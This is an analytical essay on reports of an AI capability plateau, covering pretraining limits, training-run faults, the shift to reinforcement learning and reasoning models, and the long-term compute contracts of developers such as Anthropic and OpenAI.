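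A developer can still be short of particular kinds of text. Two of Bloomberg's sources said Orion was weak at coding partly because it had too little code to train on. OpenAI tried to fill gaps with synthetic data (text written by other models). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports an employee's concern that text from GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 could make Orion resemble those older models. Lila Tretikov, formerly a deputy technology chief at Microsoft, told Bloomberg that developers could generate unlimited synthetic data but struggled to make it varied and good.

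In an OpenAI talk about GPT-4.5 in April 2025, a researcher said that the company had become "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data, after years in which computing power was the main limit. The researcher expected methods that learn more from the same text to bring gains of "10% here, 20% there". To replace a 3.2-fold increase in text, a developer would need about 12 gains of 10%, or between six and seven gains of 20%. Developers can therefore raise the data limit, though more slowly than by downloading more of the web. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis was arguing that the supply of good data had grown because developers were willing to pay for it. Three companies that supplied human-made data and training tasks each had annualised revenue of more than $1 billion.

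### Faults that small tests miss

A model can also disappoint because something went wrong in training. Developers test designs on small models first, but some faults appear only in a very large run.

Hardware failure is the simplest example. If each chip breaks down once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 chips will have a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 100,000 will have one about every 26 minutes. In a tightly coordinated run, one failed chip can stop all the others until engineers restart from the last saved copy. GPT-4.5 was too large for a single cluster, so OpenAI had to coordinate several. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on the April talk, quotes a speaker saying that failure rates were "quite significant" early in the run because the hardware was new. The project took about two years and needed "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

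Software faults can be even harder to find. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers saw several seemingly unrelated problems, including crashes once every hundred or thousand steps. When they voted on the likely cause, the correct answer, a bug in an ordinary function for adding numbers, got the fewest votes. The function went wrong only in a rarely used part of the code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that the bug had also been causing silent errors, so the run could continue with wrong results. If a bug occurs once in 1,000 steps, a test of 100 steps has about a 90% chance of missing it.

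A flawed design choice can pass small tests that don't exercise it. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, argued that this happened with Behemoth. A language model predicts each token from earlier ones, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this work. To save computation, Meta cut the text into blocks. In most layers of the model, each token had access only to earlier tokens in its own block, so the first token in a block had access to none. If a block holds 8,000 tokens, a test that uses only the first 2,000 will never reach a boundary. The fault would also barely affect the average loss, because nearby text is enough to predict most tokens. But when a long chain of reasoning runs across several blocks, the model can lose track of earlier steps. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta lacked the tests to notice this.

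Meta also divided Behemoth into "experts", parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens. During training, each expert chose its tokens from a batch that might contain 128,000 of them. When a model answers a customer, it writes one token at a time, so the experts have very few to choose from. Meta changed the method partway through training, and Patel and colleagues believe Behemoth would have been better if Meta had used the later method throughout. Meta also switched to its own collection of web text during the run and had trouble cleaning it. Patel and colleagues were outside analysts, and Meta has not confirmed their account.

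Methods that work for a small model may need changing for a large one. Lockwood's *Llama 4* quotes Meta as saying that it had to discard 95% of its fine-tuning examples for a large model, compared with 50% for smaller ones.

Faulty tests can make a training run look more successful than it is. OpenAI measured progress partly by how well a model predicted the company's own private code, which the model should never have seen. Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI found, during experiments for GPT-4.5, that someone had copied parts of this code from public sources. The model had memorised those parts from its training data, so its good results on them did not show that it could handle new code. A developer that misses such an error may go ahead with an expensive run because of an improvement that isn't real.

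Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops large runs to examine them and then restarts them, and that it did so with GPT-4. A report that a developer has restarted a run is therefore weak evidence that the run failed.

### Why a steady fall in loss can feel small

Employees compared Orion's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By OpenAI's numbering convention, that jump used a hundredfold increase in compute, while GPT-4.5 used a tenfold increase. With the 2022 constants, each tenfold increase leaves about 70% of the loss above the irreducible level. If this excess loss starts at 1, a hundredfold increase lowers it by 0.508, to 0.492. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.147, to 0.345, which is 29% as large a fall. The scaling law therefore predicted an improvement "far smaller" than the previous one.

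Bloomberg's sources compared Orion's improvement with the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is a fairer comparison. By the same convention, that jump was a tenfold increase, so the law predicts that loss should fall about 70% as much for Orion as it did then. This makes the sources' disappointment harder to explain by arithmetic alone. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* reports that OpenAI disputed their assessment, saying that GPT-4.5's improvement on standard tests was similar to that earlier jump.

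Customers had also received some of the improvement over GPT-4 before GPT-4.5 appeared. GPT-4 had been on sale for almost two years, but most users were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had kept updating. Testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of request. (Chen rounded these figures up to 60% and almost 70%.)

Improvement is also hard to notice when most questions are easy. If a model already gives a good answer to 95 of a user's 100 questions, a successor that makes half as many mistakes will improve only two or three answers. GPT-4.5's large gain on obscure factual questions would matter a great deal to someone who relied on such facts, but many users would rarely notice it. OpenAI's own staff had trouble describing the benefit in terms that an investor could put a price on. One speaker in the April talk said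 that a lower loss brought greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

### Telling the explanations apart

Weak, cancelled and late models can have different causes, and distinguishing those causes takes different kinds of evidence. Much of the coverage treated all three as signs of the same capability plateau.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Best evidence by the end of 2025 |
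|---|---|---|
| Scaling had stopped working | Carefully run models miss their predicted loss, or meet it and gain no abilities | Sutskever's remark to Reuters |
| Scaling worked but returned too little | A model meets its predicted loss, but customers won't pay enough for it | GPT-4.5's price and early withdrawal |
| Developers had carried it out badly | A run fails because of faults that engineers can identify and correct | The account of Behemoth by Patel and colleagues |

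GPT-4.5 fits the second claim best. It improved on every test in OpenAI's comparison, and Chen said that it met its projection, yet OpenAI could offer customers something similar for much less. Chen had an obvious interest in saying that the model met its projection, as Sutskever did in the opposite view. Sales of GPT-4.5 probably understate its value, because a developer can use a large model to train cheaper ones, as Meta did with Behemoth despite that model's faults.

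A data shortage can make a scaling law appear to have failed when the developer has not supplied the data the law assumes. A training run that repeats text too often, or uses poor text, will have a higher loss than a curve for fresh text predicts. The developer would then need better data or methods that use less data, and a larger computer would not help much.

Delays are the weakest evidence that scaling has hit a wall, because they can have many causes. In early 2025, Marcus argued in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that GPT-5's continued absence was the clearest sign of a wall. But OpenAI might also have been fixing bugs, waiting for chips or working on something else. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* objected separately that pretraining is only one part of development.

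A year later, Sutskever's view was milder than the word "plateaued" had suggested. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI could do.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of GPT-4.5's loss with the forecast it made before training, which could have settled part of the argument. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had included such a comparison for GPT-4, showing that OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute. Outsiders had to wait until 2026 for loss figures that could test the plateau reports. Until then, investors had to rely on executives who were raising money, former employees who had become competitors, and anonymous staff who may have seen only part of the work.

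## Late 2024 and 2025: progress moves to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Two months before the November 2024 reports of disappointing models, OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers could now improve a model without a larger pretraining run, by giving it more reinforcement learning or by letting it write more steps for each answer.

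### How developers train a reasoning model

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt may be thousands of tokens long. A program grades the answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and the tokens in failed attempts less likely.

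One common method adjusts the model according to how each attempt's score compares with the average for the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds four times, for an average score of 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so a success changes the model three times as much as a failure. If all 16 attempts fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model must therefore already be able to solve some of the problems for this training to help, and it gets that ability from pretraining.

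When OpenAI launched o1, it published two graphs showing that the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with reinforcement learning compute and with inference compute. Toby Ord reports in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

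Part of the second gain could come from making more attempts at each problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try and can recognise a correct answer, 10 tries give it about a 10% chance of success and 100 tries give it 63%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that repeated attempts are hard to distinguish from better reasoning on a graph like OpenAI's, though it guesses that o1 was doing more than retrying.

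o1's successor, o3, had more striking results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In December 2024, François Chollet, a co-founder of the prize for the test, announced that o3 had scored 75.7% within a computing limit of $10,000 (quoted in Willison, 2024). With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, but the scores came from a separate set.

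### The same pretraining loss, a much better model

GPT-4o and o3 show how much a model can gain without better pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These scores appear to be on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's own scores are slightly closer, at 128.8 for GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3.

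OpenAI's larger pretraining run had produced a smaller gain. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about 9 points above GPT-4o, while o3 scored about 18 points above GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning also took little compute at this stage, about 10% as much as pretraining for o3, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference between GPT-4o and o3, since OpenAI had 11 months to improve other parts of its training. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with "much of the gain". The ECI may also favour reasoning models if its benchmarks contain many problems with checkable answers. On short factual questions, the small reasoning model o3-mini did far worse than GPT-4.5.

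Pretraining loss cannot measure this kind of progress because, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains, the loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, though they were released almost three years apart. Their ECI scores differ by 27 points. Across the models OpenAI sold, except GPT-4.5, loss had come close to a plateau, but capability had not reached one.

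Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still gives pretraining most of the credit, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. That fits how reinforcement learning works, since it can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes. But the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggests that OpenAI had left much of GPT-4o's potential unused.

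Open-weight models allow a check that doesn't rely on OpenAI's private figures. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the pretraining loss of the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models. Some open-weight developers may also have trained on answers from stronger closed models, which would inflate the gains at a given loss.

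### The faster trend from 2024

Epoch AI tested whether the best ECI score had begun to rise faster. It fitted two straight lines that met at a single date to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI also found that growth in the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by the research group METR, accelerated by 40% around October 2024.

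The April date is five months too early for reasoning models to explain it directly, and even the latest date in Epoch AI's 90% range, August 2024, comes before o1. The method may partly explain the early date. It fits two lines that have to meet, so if scores jumped when reasoning models appeared, the best fit would put the bend somewhat before the jump.

Epoch AI later fitted separate trends to data up to September 2026 and found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. However, its scores show that non-reasoning models also began improving faster. The highest non-reasoning score rose by only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 a year until GPT-4.5. Reasoning probably explains much of the acceleration, but other improvements in training seem to have started it.

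Within the industry-wide trend, developers sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have had the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier, though many people attribute its acceleration to AI agents that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, each company had one speed-up from this method, and the industry's best results kept improving quickly partly because Anthropic's speed-up came after OpenAI's.

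### Scaling curves with a ceiling

Developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning before they had anything like the scaling laws for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to supply one, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They fitted an S-shaped curve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives it as:

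score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here the score is the share of problems the model solves, r₀ is its score before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute spent so far. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The ceiling depends on the training method, and the method that improves fastest at first may have a lower ceiling. The table shows two hypothetical methods that both start at 20%, with B set to 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 2,000 GPU-hours, while the slow method has a ceiling of 75% and takes 20,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

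| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23.6% | 20.5% |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 20,000 | 56.4% | 47.5% |
| 200,000 | 59.6% | 70.0% |
| 2,000,000 | 60.0% | 74.5% |

A developer that compared scores after 20,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast method and then gain almost nothing from a hundred times more compute. If it fitted a curve to each method's results, it might notice that the slow method had a higher ceiling. According to the survey, real training choices involve this trade-off. Letting the model write longer answers or using more attempts for each adjustment raises the ceiling but slows early progress.

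Gains near the ceiling also run out faster than in pretraining. With DeepMind's 2022 constants, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute leaves about 70% of the reducible loss. For the fast method, the increase from 20,000 to 200,000 GPU-hours leaves only about 11% of the distance to the ceiling. More compute then gains little, and the developer has to change the method, the problems or the underlying model. In the study, a larger model that used 17 billion parameters for each token needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model, and went on to surpass it.

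Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the earlier part of a run and then extended the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores stayed close to the forecast. The model also improved steadily on AIME problems, which were outside its training set. But forecasting the rest of a run is easier than forecasting a new, much larger one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The run was also small compared with the resources behind Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to supply 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour. The study therefore gives developers a useful way to compare methods, but little assurance about the ceiling of a leading model.

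### Why reinforcement learning gets expensive

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in November 2025 that developers had nearly exhausted the gains that required little compute. On OpenAI's graphs, accuracy rose half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute. Because the scales were logarithmic, raising a score from 20% to 80% took 100 times as much inference compute, but would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Later models fitted this pattern. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute to train o3 as o1, and o3 could match o1's results with about a third of the tokens.

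Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because a model gets little information from each attempt. In pretraining, every token provides a correction, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may generate 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

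Developers could ignore this while reinforcement learning was a small part of their costs. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1 and increases the cost of reinforcement learning tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

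Each step brings a similar gain in ability, but the first adds 9% to the total and the last multiplies it by nine. In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had reached the third row, though Epoch AI thought its reinforcement learning had used between 10% and 100% as much compute as its pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5. He estimated that a developer using reinforcement learning alone would need about a million times as much of it to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

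Epoch AI has made a related argument, that compute for reinforcement learning must grow more slowly once it takes up a large share of training compute. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fourfold a year, starting with 1 unit for pretraining and 0.1 for reinforcement learning. If all the growth goes into reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning compute grows 34-fold in the first year, to 3.4 units. In the second year it can grow only 4.9-fold, and after that it grows only slightly faster than the total.

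Ord's numbers rest on limited evidence, mostly OpenAI's graphs for a few tests, and OpenAI had not released the amounts of compute behind those graphs. He also assumes that the method stays much the same. Khatri and colleagues showed that a better method or a larger model can change both the ceiling and the compute needed to approach it. The argument about growth is stronger, because it depends only on reinforcement learning having to share a budget.

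### What the 2026 models show

The best ECI scores kept rising into 2026, which suggests that gains from reasoning had not run out after GPT-5. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ten months after GPT-5, scored 162.5, which was 12.5 points higher. That is about 15 points a year, the same pace as before. No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 1 September, but under three months is too short to indicate a plateau.

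However, the 2026 models also had better pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. OpenAI's earlier models are a better test of what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could do without the improvement in pretraining. The table uses Epoch AI's scores.

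| OpenAI models | ECI gain | Gain per year | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to o3 (April 2025) | 18.3 | 20 | Roughly unchanged |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.3 | 10 | Little changed |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8 | 13 | Falling quickly |

OpenAI's rate of improvement halved after o3, then partly recovered once pretraining began to improve again, as one would expect from the work of Ord and Epoch AI. These figures cover only one company, and each score could be off by two or three points. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 also includes the one-time gain from introducing reasoning. Still, the figures suggest that reinforcement learning alone would not have sustained the pace of early 2025.

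Ivanov similarly found that, at a fixed loss, open-weight models were still improving through July 2026, but at about half the overall rate. Ord was probably right that reinforcement learning would bring smaller gains for the money. But he was too pessimistic about scaling as a whole, and wrote that pretraining "had stalled" shortly before it recovered.

### Costs move from training to use

Reasoning models shift some of the cost of a model's ability from training to use. Ord estimates that training the earliest ones cost only about 1% more than training the models they were based on, but getting their best results could take 30 times as much inference compute. The developer pays for that compute with every answer, so it cannot spread the cost over more customers as it can with pretraining.

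Suppose a model answers questions for 1 cent each. Its developer could spend $1 billion on pretraining a larger model that answers for 3 cents, or $10 million on teaching the existing model to reason, which raises the cost of each answer to 30 cents. Teaching the model to reason is cheaper overall until it has given about 3.7 billion answers. At 100 million answers a day, that would take 37 days.

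This arrangement limits what a developer can lose on a disappointing model. The developer risks $10 million before launch instead of $1 billion, and can offer shorter answers if customers won't pay for long reasoning. But the developer may reach a return plateau more easily, because a customer who thinks the better answer is worth only 20 cents will never pay enough to cover its cost.

More reinforcement learning can bring the inference bill back down, since a tenfold increase lets a model reach the same result with about a third of the tokens. A developer that spends $300 million on inference would save $200 million, so it should be willing to raise its spending on reinforcement learning from $10 million to $100 million. The next tenfold increase would cost a further $900 million, and would pay for itself only if the inference bill exceeded $1.35 billion. As a developer's sales grow, it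 can therefore afford more reinforcement learning than Ord's comparison with pretraining suggests.

The shift towards inference has been uneven. Ord wrote that leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them. But by Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent four times as much on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026 as on serving customers. Training and running a model also overlap, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers.

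That similarity makes hardware easier to reuse. Pretraining needs a very large number of closely coordinated chips, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question. A developer that gives up on a larger pretraining run can therefore use the cluster for reinforcement learning or to serve reasoning models, which need far more computation for each answer. In the two-firm example, a builder that could recover half its cost after a plateau would accept a higher chance of one. Reasoning models may have encouraged construction by offering another use for the hardware, even among developers who doubted that pretraining would keep producing gains.

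A developer still has to order inference capacity years ahead, so its costs depend only partly on use, and it may end up with more chips than its customers need.

### Finding another input in time

The plateau reports of November 2024 were partly right about pretraining but wrong about AI progress as a whole. Developers got around the limit on pretraining by scaling reinforcement learning and using longer reasoning, much as chipmakers turned to multi-core processors when clock speeds stopped rising. Anyone forecasting a capability plateau therefore has to consider what else developers could scale, including methods they have not yet published.

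When one way of improving models stalls, another may not be ready to replace it. OpenAI had a working reasoning model before the disappointment with Orion became public, but its investors could not have planned on that timing. Reinforcement learning also depended on pretraining, since it works better on a stronger pretrained model, and it suited mathematics and programming better than work whose quality a computer cannot check.

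A developer with contracts into the 2030s may need several such substitutes. If it needs three, and each has an independent 80% chance of arriving before the money runs out, the chance that all three do is about 51%. The 80% is invented, and one success in 2024 is too little evidence to estimate the real figure.

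## 2025 and 2026: commitments signed years ahead of the evidence

By the end of 2026, leading developers had committed to spend far more on future computing than they had ever spent on computing. Anthropic disclosed its contracts that autumn, before selling shares to the public, so outsiders could see how much it owed, when the payments were due and how little its customers had committed to pay it.

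### Lead times for data centres, power and chips

A developer that needs a thousand chips for two months can rent them from a cloud provider within days, but anyone planning a larger project has to wait for computing capacity that hasn't been built yet. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates.

| Investment in computing | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Nothing, since it can rent chips | Almost none |
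| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The slowest item determines when a data centre can start earning revenue, because chips that arrive in six months can't run until the building has electricity. Power may take longer than the table shows. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI chose a figure near the low end because it expects AI companies to avoid some of the delays. It puts the lead time at four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts.

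Chip factories set a more distant limit. Upgrading one requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive and then have to be installed. A new factory takes around three years to build, and permits can add more time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, produced one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. An investment of $300 billion could require tens of millions of chips or more.

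Epoch AI concluded that these delays would slow the growth of computing. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI expected it to do so around 2035. The slowdown would affect training runs later than construction, because a developer can move chips from other work to training, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

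A company can also respond to a longer wait by ordering earlier. That keeps construction growing, but the company has to commit more money before it knows what the last round of spending achieved.

### The arithmetic of early commitment

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing this year, its spending has tripled every year, and it always signs for the next two years in advance. So far it has spent:

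1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = $1.5 billion

The developer's contracts for the next two years total $12 billion ($3 billion plus $9 billion), which is 89% of the $13.5 billion it has spent or promised so far. If it discovers a plateau today, it will have promised all $12 billion before it could see the plateau and before receiving any of the capacity that money buys.

For spending that grows by a factor of g each year, with contracts signed L years ahead, the share still to be paid is:

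share = 1 − 1/g^L

| Yearly growth | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead | 4 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 41% | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| 2.2-fold | 55% | 79% | 91% | 96% |
| 3-fold | 67% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

Slower growth reduces the exposure considerably. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and contracts cover two years, the unpaid bill is 4.6 times the current year's spending, compared with 12 times if spending triples each year. But longer lead times can cancel the benefit. A developer growing 1.7-fold a year with four years of contracts is almost as exposed as one that triples its spending each year with two years of contracts.

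The formula assumes steady growth, orders that match the plan, a plateau that becomes obvious on a single day, and contracts that nobody can cancel. If the developer that tripled its spending could cancel half of its future orders for free, it would owe $6 billion instead of $12 billion. That would still be 80% of everything it had spent or still owed, because it had spent so little before.

Ordering the chips last helps about as much. If chips make up 60% of the cost and the developer orders them only six months ahead, while signing for buildings and power two years ahead, the unpaid bill falls to about $5.5 billion. A developer that signs for finished cloud capacity gives up this option, because the contract covers the chips as well as the building.

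### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows that the company buys mostly under long contracts, while most of its sales depend on usage. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. Kahn reports that roughly 80% of it came from businesses that pay for what they use and can often leave at short notice. Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases.

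The October filing left the total blank, so analysts added up the parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimated it at about $800 billion, including about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's AI chips through the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic gave a figure of $895.4 billion on 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion and published a schedule. The table is based on EconoTimes' account of that schedule.

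| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The yearly average falls after 2030 only because Anthropic has signed fewer contracts for that period so far.

By Parekh's account, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion. It had therefore used about $9 billion of investors' money, along with roughly $21 billion of revenue since 2023. Adding the third quarter's costs brings its total spending to about $50 billion. About 95% of the money Anthropic had spent or promised was still to be paid. Counting only payments due by 2030, the share was about 90%, close to the formula's result for a developer that triples its spending and commits two years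 ahead.

Kahn puts Anthropic's contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, roughly 1% of what the company later reported owing. Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, the company would earn about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its computing commitments for the next 12 months. It would also have roughly $250 billion in cash, including the proceeds of its November share sale. If its other costs were $20 billion a year, an invented figure, the cash would last until about the end of 2030, when payments under the existing contracts drop. Anthropic could therefore survive several years without growth, but only by spending nearly all the money investors had given it. A price war would use up the cash sooner.

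### What Anthropic told investors about the risk

Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026). The company's warnings about its computing contracts concern sales. To pay for the contracts, it wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It also expects its revenue growth rate to decline and says it might have to cut prices.

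A capability plateau is one way those warnings could come true, but Anthropic was telling investors to expect technical progress to speed up. According to new text that Rijo quotes from the November amendment, the company might "imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, slower progress would threaten that plan as well as next year's sales.

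### The price of waiting

The third quarter showed the risk of ordering too little computing in advance. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Anthropic said the short-term computing cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

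That difference in price gives a developer a reason to sign early even when it is unsure about demand. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 under a long contract, whether or not the developer uses it, and s if rented at short notice. Let p be the chance that the developer will need the unit. Signing early costs 1, while waiting costs p × s on average, so signing early is cheaper when:

p > 1/s

If short-term capacity costs 50% more than capacity under a long-term contract, the developer should sign for any unit it is at least 67% likely to need. If short-term capacity costs twice as much, the threshold falls to 50%. A developer that follows this rule will sometimes pay for capacity it doesn't use, even if its forecasts are sound.

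The rule does not account for bankruptcy, which is why Amodei wanted an amount that Anthropic could afford even in a poor scenario. It also treats each developer separately, but if every developer's demand depends on AI continuing to improve, they may all find in the same year that they ordered too much.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI announced larger sums earlier, with less detail. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. The commitments were about 70 times that revenue, compared with about 13 times annualised third-quarter revenue for Anthropic a year later.

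However, the figures may not measure the same thing. Altman's total combined several large partnerships, and OpenAI has not published which parts it must pay for regardless of use. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was targeting a much lower total, about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. That is closer to Anthropic's $451.6 billion over a similar period. The lower figure suggests OpenAI could still postpone or scale back some of what it had announced.

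PitchBook (2026) reports that OpenAI has also filed a prospectus, but confidentially. Until OpenAI publishes it, outsiders cannot draw up a payment schedule like the one Anthropic provided.

### Spending and revenue across the industry

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimates that the AI build-out will require $10.3 trillion of infrastructure investment through 2032. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that this averages 3.6% of GDP a year, more than America invested on average during its railway, highway, electricity grid or telecommunications booms. Britain's railway boom peaked at about twice that share of national income, so the AI figure is very high but not unprecedented.

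According to Peck, the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX had spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they had earned from AI. They argue that investors will probably lose patience. By Peck's account, the investment pays off only if these companies' AI revenue grows three- to fourfold in 2027 and keeps up that pace for ten years. Tripling revenue every year for ten years would multiply it by about 59,000, so the economists presumably mean that revenue must reach three or four times its present level and stay there.

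Such a gap would appear even if every investment were profitable. Suppose each $100 spent on data centres brings in $30 a year for five years, starting the year after. A company that spends $100, $200 and $400 in successive years will have spent $700 by the end of the third year and earned only $120, though it will eventually earn $1,050. The gap therefore shows how much depends on future revenue, but not whether that revenue will arrive. The comparison also understates the gap, because the companies have to pay for electricity and staff out of their revenue.

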